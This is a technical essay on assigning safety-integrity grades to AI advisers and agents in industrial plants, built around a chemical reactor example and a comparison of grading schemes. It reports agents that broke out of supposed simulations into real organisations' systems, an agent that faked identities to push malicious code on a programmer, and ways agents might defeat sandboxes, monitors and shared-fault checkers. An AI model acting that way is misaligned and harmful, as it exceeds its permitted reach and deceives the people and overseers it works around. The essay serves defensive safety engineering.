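To grade the agent that writes the company's minutes, an analyst would first list what it could read, change, buy or send through its accounts, tools and network connections. The analyst would then ask what the worst credible misuse of each could do. An agent that can only receive a transcript and return a summary could at worst produce a misleading document. But if it can also log in to the company's network with an engineer's password that gives access to the pump controls, it should get the same grade as the pump's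 controller, even though its task is the same.

The company could do the work required for the higher grade, but removing the password would be much cheaper. It could give the agent its own account with access only to transcripts, and put the pump on a separate network. The limit has to come from something outside the model, because the model may misread or ignore an instruction to leave the pump alone.

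The barrier then needs its own assurance level, which the company can work out as it would for a shutdown system. Suppose the agent does 2,000 tasks a year, and once in 20,000 tasks it tries something that would stop the pump. That is one attempt every ten years. If people will tolerate one such stoppage in 2,000 years, the barrier may fail with a probability of at most

(1/2,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.005

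which is SIL 2. If the company gives the agent ten times as much work, it will make an attempt every year, and the barrier will need SIL 3.

The main advantage of grading by reach is that engineers know how to assure a firewall or a mechanical stop much better than they know how to assure a model. Grading by reach also fits Adelard's view that fully autonomous AI in nuclear plants should have either no safety significance or external constraints. But someone has to check that the barrier exists. Lu and Bengio describe three incidents in which Anthropic's models were told that they were in simulations without internet access. A configuration error had left the machines connected, and the agents got into the systems of three real organisations. One newer model stopped when it concluded that its target was probably real, but an older one carried on.

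Many useful agents cannot work behind such a narrow barrier. A purchasing agent has to spend money, and an agent that repairs software has to change it. For such agents, Lu and Bengio propose using separate software to check each important action in advance and then allow it, block it or refer it to a person. They also propose copying the agent's activity through a one-way channel to a monitor that the agent cannot influence.

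One of the checkers would be Bengio's "Scientist AI", a model trained only to predict consequences, not to pursue goals. If an agent proposed a software update, for instance, the checker would estimate the chance that the update would interrupt an essential service. Such a checker might well be less prone to deception than the agent. But it would still be a learned model, so engineers would have to show that its predictions were reliable, and that it did not miss the same problems as the agent, before crediting it as a safeguard. Conventional limits on spending or access are easier to justify and should come first.

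### Where permissions are not enough

The calculation for the barrier treats the agent's attempts as random, like rises in pressure, but a capable agent may look for a weak point and try again when one route fails. A flaw in the barrier is a systematic fault, so once one agent finds it, every copy of that agent can use it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has High cybersecurity capability and can act by itself for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitors meant to contain it. The permissions list for such a model therefore shows only the minimum it could reach.

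The systems an agent can reach determine how much harm it could do, and its capability tier indicates how strong the barrier to those systems must be. An ordinary software permission might be enough to keep a weak model from controlling a pump. If the model is graded Critical in cybersecurity, the company should assume it could defeat the permission and use a physically separate network instead.

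An agent can also cause harm by influencing people. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by Lu and Bengio, an agent invented online identities and pressed a real programmer to accept malicious code. An analyst who listed only the agent's technical permissions would have seen that it could send messages, but might not have considered what the recipients could do. An agent's reach should include the actions it could plausibly persuade someone to take. For the minutes, a summary could convince a plant manager to switch off the pump. If analysts followed every chain of influence that far, almost every agent would get the highest grade, so they would have to stop where an independent check would catch the mistake.

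Limiting a model's permissions does not prevent two other dangers. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only text from the model, which even a summariser with no tools can supply. A thief who copies the model can run it without its developer's restrictions. In both cases the harm depends on what the model knows and can do, so the developer has to grade the model and protect it accordingly. An operator who wants to use the model on a pump still needs a separate grade for that job.

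## One AI system classified as adviser and as agent

A company that wants to use a general-purpose model in a plant has to assign an assurance level to each of the model's functions itself, and the level depends on which classification scheme it picks. A hypothetical chemical plant shows how much the levels can differ. Its reactor needs constant cooling. If the cooling fails while raw material keeps flowing in, the temperature and pressure rise until the vessel bursts, which could kill several people.

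Suppose the cooling fails dangerously once in 10 years, and the owners will tolerate a burst vessel once in 20,000 years. A conventional shutdown system, with its own sensors and valve, stops the feed when the reactor gets too hot. It fails once in 5,000 demands, a probability of 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band. The vessel should therefore burst only once in 50,000 years, which leaves some margin.

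The company could use the model to help with cooling problems in four ways:

- It retrieves the approved procedure for an alarm and shows it to the operator.
- It reads the alarms and trends and recommends an action, which the operator carries out by hand.
- It adjusts one setting, the feed rate, between 60% and 100% of normal. Mechanical stops on the valve prevent anything outside that range.
- It plans and executes sequences, such as starting a standby pump, opening its valves and cutting the feed, without anyone approving each step.

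These correspond to the four levels that Adelard uses for nuclear plants. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the OECD divides autonomy a little differently, separating a system that only recommends from one that carries out its own suggestion once a person approves. That distinction matters in a control room because an operator who has to start a pump by hand will probably look at its gauges, while one who clicks "approve" may not.

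### The same model under five schemes

A dagger (†) marks an entry that depends on an assumption. For the last row, the model's developer has graded it Critical in cybersecurity.

| Scheme | Retrieves procedures | Recommends actions | Adjusts the feed rate | Plans and executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL method | No SIL†: the shutdown system provides all the protection | No SIL†: same reason | No SIL†: ordinary control, outside the shutdown system | No SIL† if it cannot reach the shutdown system, otherwise SIL 3 |
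| Military matrix | Index 2†: safety-critical information, backed by independent safeguards | Index 2†: same reason, but index 1 if the operator must act at once | Index 1: controls hardware, and a failure could end in deaths | Index 1: same reason |
| ISO/IEC usage level | D†: shows approved text and cannot affect the shutdown system | C: meant to make shutdowns rarer | C: changes how often the shutdown system has to act | C†: same reason, but A1 if it can trigger the emergency shutdown |
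| EU AI Act | Not high-risk†: the list omits chemical plants | Not high-risk†: same reason | Not high-risk†: same reason | Not high-risk†: same reason |
| Capability tier | Critical: the tier belongs to the model | Critical: same reason | Critical: same reason | Critical: same reason |

The SIL entries are valid only if the company chose its shutdown system without relying on the model. If the company used the model's advice to justify a cheaper system, the advice would become part of the protection and need its own failure target.

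Even without a SIL, the model can make the plant more dangerous by causing extra demands. The shutdown system can handle (1/20,000) ÷ 0.0002 = 0.25 demands a year. Cooling failures already account for 0.1, so the model may add at most 0.15, or about one every seven years. To show this for the agent with 95% confidence from plant operation alone, the company would need 20 years without a demand caused by the agent.

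In the military matrix, index 2 depends on counting the operator's own gauges as a second safeguard, in addition to the shutdown system. An analyst who did not count them would put all four configurations at index 1. The ISO/IEC entry for retrieval depends on operators treating the model as a search tool. If they would wait for its answer before acting, level C fits better. The EU entries apply only if the model is not part of regulated pressure equipment.

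The other schemes do not apply to a chemical company. Aviation's assurance levels and EASA's AI levels cover only aviation, IEC 61226 covers nuclear plants, the medical rules apply only where there is a medical purpose, and Canada's directive covers administrative decisions by federal departments. The military standard is not binding on the company either, but its matrix is the clearest example of a grade that depends on how much control the software has.

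### Where the schemes agree and disagree

A more accurate model would leave almost every entry in the table unchanged. Accuracy becomes relevant later, as part of the evidence.

The schemes disagree partly because they grade different things. A SIL applies to a function, and a military index applies to the software's part in a hazard. The ISO/IEC level describes the AI's position relative to the safety function, the EU class depends on the purpose for which the system is sold, and the developer's capability tier applies to the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that capability tiers may be an analogue of SILs. The analogy is loose, because a model's tier stays the same whatever function it performs.

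A model's criticality is also hard to grade when its functions are unknown. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes six reviewers' attempt to grade Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had published an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, but no analysis of how critical the model was. The reviewers used the car industry's factors of severity, exposure and controllability. They could not determine exposure, because "internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, but they concluded that the criticality was probably high. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, similarly worry that AI developers define the system's boundary too narrowly in their safety frameworks.

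In this example, human control lowers the military grade by at most one step. It does not affect the EU classification or the capability tiers. It affects the safety integrity level (SIL) only if analysts count on an operator to prevent some of the demands on the safety function.

The schemes also differ in how they treat a failure that kills several people. It falls well inside the military's top severity class but far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Under the SIL method, the owners and regulators have to choose how often such a failure would be tolerable.

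The methods disagree most about what to do when nobody can supply the evidence. A large general-purpose model is probably in ISO/IEC's technology class III, so that scheme offers no way to justify using it to recommend, adjust or plan, whereas the SIL method gives all three configurations "no SIL". *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* points out that the software tables in the current IEC 61508 recommend against AI for functions that need SIL 2 or higher, although that entry was written for AI that corrects faults, long before language models.

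*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not use AI to detect obstacles on the track, because lives depend on it and the function needs a high safety integrity level (SIL). The American military lets a manager accept the risk of unfinished work. AI developers largely judge their own evidence, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes them for redefining terms such as "safety case" in ways that break with established safety thresholds.

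A refusal is the better default for the chemical plant because the company can always use a simpler configuration, and the people near the reactor have not agreed to accept the risk.

### One model in several places

Once a company has bought a general-purpose model, it can use the model for a second job at little extra cost. Analysts may then grade the two jobs separately, a problem that all these schemes can miss.

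Suppose the model advises control-room operators and also schedules tests of the shutdown valve. It has wrongly inferred from old maintenance notes that the reactor's temperature sensor tends to read high. It therefore advises the operators to wait when the temperature climbs, which doubles the demands on the shutdown system to 0.2 a year. When scheduling valve tests, it treats past shutdowns as false alarms and recommends testing every two years instead of every year. If hidden valve faults cause nearly all the shutdown system's failures, the longer interval doubles the system's probability of failure to 0.0004.

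| What goes wrong | Demands a year | Probability of failure | Burst vessel, once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 50,000 years |
| Control-room advice only | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 25,000 years |
| Valve tests only | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 25,000 years |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 12,500 years |

An analyst examining either job alone would find that the plant still met its target of 20,000 years, but with both jobs counted, the plant misses it. The two jobs are also likely to fail together because their failures share a cause. An update can also suddenly change how the system does every job. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that a model's supplier may alter it and the system's owner may have no control over the change.

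A similar problem arises when a second copy of the model checks the first. Reliability engineers use a beta factor for this, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with another component. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. If a share β of the wrong recommendations would mislead the checker too, then

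largest possible reduction in wrong advice = 1 ÷ β

With β = 0.1, the checker can cut wrong advice by at most a factor of ten, even if it catches all other errors. A tenfold reduction is just enough to lower a grade by one level. The paper also cites a finding that nine language models from seven families, used as judges, provided only about two independent votes. Buying the checker from another supplier may therefore help less than it seems.

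*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) discusses the same problem in software written by AI. If an agent misunderstands what a program should do, it may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and the program will pass them. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it does not pick up the misunderstanding from the first agent's code or explanations. The paper leaves open whether this is enough when both agents use the same model.

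Fixed rules have done better than a language-model judge in at least one experiment. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated an acetone plant and tested language-model agents on 20 sets of faults. Conventional safety functions, which the agents could not bypass, protected the plant throughout. The plant stopped in 18 of the 20 cases with no agent, and in 13 with the smallest of the four models acting unchecked. Adding a language model to judge each action raised the number of stops to 15, and adding fixed checks of evidence, authority and procedure reduced it to 7.

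The difference between 13 and 15 may be due to chance, but the judge did not help. This result comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With the other three models, the versions with checks had 5 to 8 stops.

Conventional checks can share a weakness with the model too. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) let a model try out actions in a simulated chemical plant before proposing one, and the software that screened its proposals used the same simulation. Alhazmi made the simulation exact to isolate the model's own mistakes. In a real plant, an error in the simulation could lead the model to propose a bad action and the screening software to approve it.

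### An adapted procedure

The procedure below combines the schemes and evidence discussed so far, and no standards body has adopted it. Grading by reach comes from nuclear practice, judging severity as if there were no safeguards comes from the military guide, and limiting the credit given to people as a safeguard comes from the process industry.

1. State the function. List everything the model could affect, both through its permissions and through the people who read its output.
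2. List the ways it could fail, including silence, late advice and advice that is wrong but plausible.
3. Set the severity as if nobody will notice the failure.
4. Give credit for a check only if trials have shown how many errors it catches, it has time to work, and it does not depend on the model.
5. Find out whether the same model does other jobs in the plant or checks its own output. Work out what happens if it goes wrong in all of them at once.
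6. If the evidence falls short of what the severity demands, refuse the use or choose a simpler configuration.

### The recommending configuration, step by step

The model's function is to recommend an action when the cooling falters. It can read alarms, trends and procedures, and it can display text, but it cannot send commands. However, it can affect much more through the operator. Operators can bypass the shutdown system for maintenance, and a model that misclassified a real temperature rise as a sensor fault might recommend a bypass during an emergency. The company could guard against this by requiring a supervisor who does not see the model's advice to approve every bypass.

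The model could fail in many ways, such as saying nothing, answering too late, naming the wrong pump or advising the operator to wait. It might also identify the fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to expose this combination. For example, a model may recognise a loss of cooling but rely on a suspect flow measurement when it decides what to do.

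Unnecessary advice also belongs on the list. Alhazmi found that models stabilised almost every disturbance that would otherwise have tripped the simulated plant, but they also intervened in some that would have corrected themselves. In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, no single action they evaluated would have kept the plant running. An assistant that always suggests a remedy could waste the operator's time when the right response is to shut down.

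Bad advice could contribute to several deaths, so the advisory function gets the same severity rating as a burst vessel, regardless of how the operator might respond.

Credit for the operator takes more work. Suppose operators consult the model 200 times a year, and one recommendation in 100 is dangerous, meaning that it would cause a demand on the shutdown system if the operator followed it. That makes two dangerous recommendations a year. The shutdown system can cope with only 0.15 extra demands, so the operators would have to catch at least

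1 − (0.15 ÷ 2) = 0.925

of them. The process industry would not credit them with more than 0.9, and most of the trials with doctors found much lower rates. On these figures, the company should not install the model with the operator as the only check.

It could put conventional software between the model and the screen, to block any recommendation to raise the feed, reduce the cooling or bypass the shutdown system. If this filter stopped four dangerous recommendations in five, 0.4 a year would still reach the operators, who would need to catch

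1 − (0.15 ÷ 0.4) = 0.625

of them. That is a more realistic demand on people. But the filter removes the obvious errors, so the ones that reach the operators will probably be harder to notice. Trials must therefore use errors that have passed the filter. Seven catches in a row would support a rate above 0.625 with 95% confidence, although the company should test several crews, with other alarms sounding and no warning that the advice may be wrong.

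The company also needs evidence for the other figures. It could replay past disturbances in a simulator. If 299 representative cases produced no dangerous recommendation, that would support a rate below one in 100 with the same confidence.

If the reactor can go from normal to the shutdown limit in three minutes, operators do not have time to compare the advice with their gauges, and they should get no credit as a safeguard. The plan would then fail, because the 0.4 dangerous recommendations a year would exceed the 0.15 that the shutdown system can handle.

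Next, the company has to look for other uses of the model. If the model also writes the alarm summary, an operator who checks a recommendation against the summary is comparing two outputs of the same model, so the original gauges and alarms have to stay on the screen. Engineers should keep scheduling the valve tests without the model.

If the crews in the trials caught only half of the errors that passed the filter, the total would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 demands a year. That is more than the 0.25 the plant can tolerate, so the company should fall back on retrieving procedures. If the crews did well enough, the company could install the assistant, but it would still need the SIL 3 shutdown system and would have to repeat the tests when the supplier changed the model.

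The configuration that adjusts the feed rate could be easier to approve than the adviser, although it acts without human approval. Mechanical stops prevent it from raising the feed above normal. If a lower feed is always safe, its worst possible failure is to leave the feed unchanged when the cooling fails, as would happen without the model. It would add few demands unless operators came to rely on it and reacted more slowly. The military matrix grades it more strictly than the adviser because it controls hardware. The stricter grading seems wrong here, since a mechanical stop works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

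### How published proposals compare

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) combines the ordinary SIL with the complexity of the AI's task to give an "AI-SIL", which engineers use to choose development and testing methods. Complexity is judged by how varied the inputs are and how little the task constrains the output. The feed-rate controller reads a few sensors and produces one number, while the adviser reads free text and can write almost anything. At the same SIL, the adviser's task would therefore be more complex and require more rigorous methods.

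The method usefully corrects schemes that treat advice as the easier case, but it starts from a safety integrity level (SIL) that someone has already assigned. If analysts decide that the adviser needs no SIL, there is no level to raise for its complexity, so the company would still have to grade the harm that bad advice can do.

Several proposals from 2026 set permissions for an agent's actions instead of giving the agent a single grade. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, would let an agent take actions of low or moderate criticality with permission issued in advance. Each highly critical action would need its own authorisation, and each irreversible one would need a person's approval. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) reserves high-voltage switching for people, however confident the agent is.

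*CASEL* (2026) is more permissive. It multiplies the estimated chance that an action is wrong by the estimated severity of the consequences, and stops the agent from acting directly if the product is too high. An irreversible action can therefore go ahead without approval if the estimated chance of error is low enough. For a reactor, safety would then depend too heavily on an estimate that engineers have found very hard to justify.

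Goujon has a better rule for such estimates. An agent's reports about itself, such as its intent or how well an action fits its goals, may add restrictions but never remove them. In the control room, a low-confidence recommendation could go to a supervisor, but a high-confidence one would still have to go through the filter. Goujon's model is for company information systems, and nobody has yet measured how well it works.

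Reversibility is a useful test for software but must be applied carefully in a plant, because a recommendation to a reactor operator is reversible only until the operator acts on it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into 12 classes and lists recommendations as fully reversible. It also observes that an autonomous agent that can only read data is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. This comparison is a good argument against grading by autonomy alone.

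*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), says that an agent can undo a change to a program's code but not a command to a chemical process. The paper rates an agent from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. The capability rating sets an upper limit on the permission rating, which reviewers then lower until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the system instead of deploying it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also limits an agent's independence separately from its permission to take part in an action.

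One of ExxonMobil's two examples is very close to the recommending configuration. An assistant helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice, partly because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues argue that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, but they also write that nobody can independently verify the assistant's outputs against an external source of truth. Conventional software checks each step of the assistant's reasoning and may catch many errors, but engineers have only their expert judgement to find the rest. The adapted procedure would give no credit for the engineers' review until a trial had shown how many errors they catch.

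Misra and colleagues' *ADMITBench* comes closest to a test that the chemical company could use. It checks each proposed action against a profile of the particular plant. The action must rest on valid evidence, address the hazard, stay within the model's authority and the plant's procedures, and have acceptable physical consequences. Failing any one of these checks rules the action out, whereas in Canada's questionnaire a high score elsewhere could make up for a failure. Holding, verifying and referring the problem to someone else all count as proper answers.

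The released version covers two simulated process units, and Misra and colleagues state that it does not replace hazard studies or SIL verification. It also does not test whether operators notice bad advice. The company could use it to estimate how often the model recommends something dangerous, but would still need trials with its own crews to find out how many of those recommendations they would follow.
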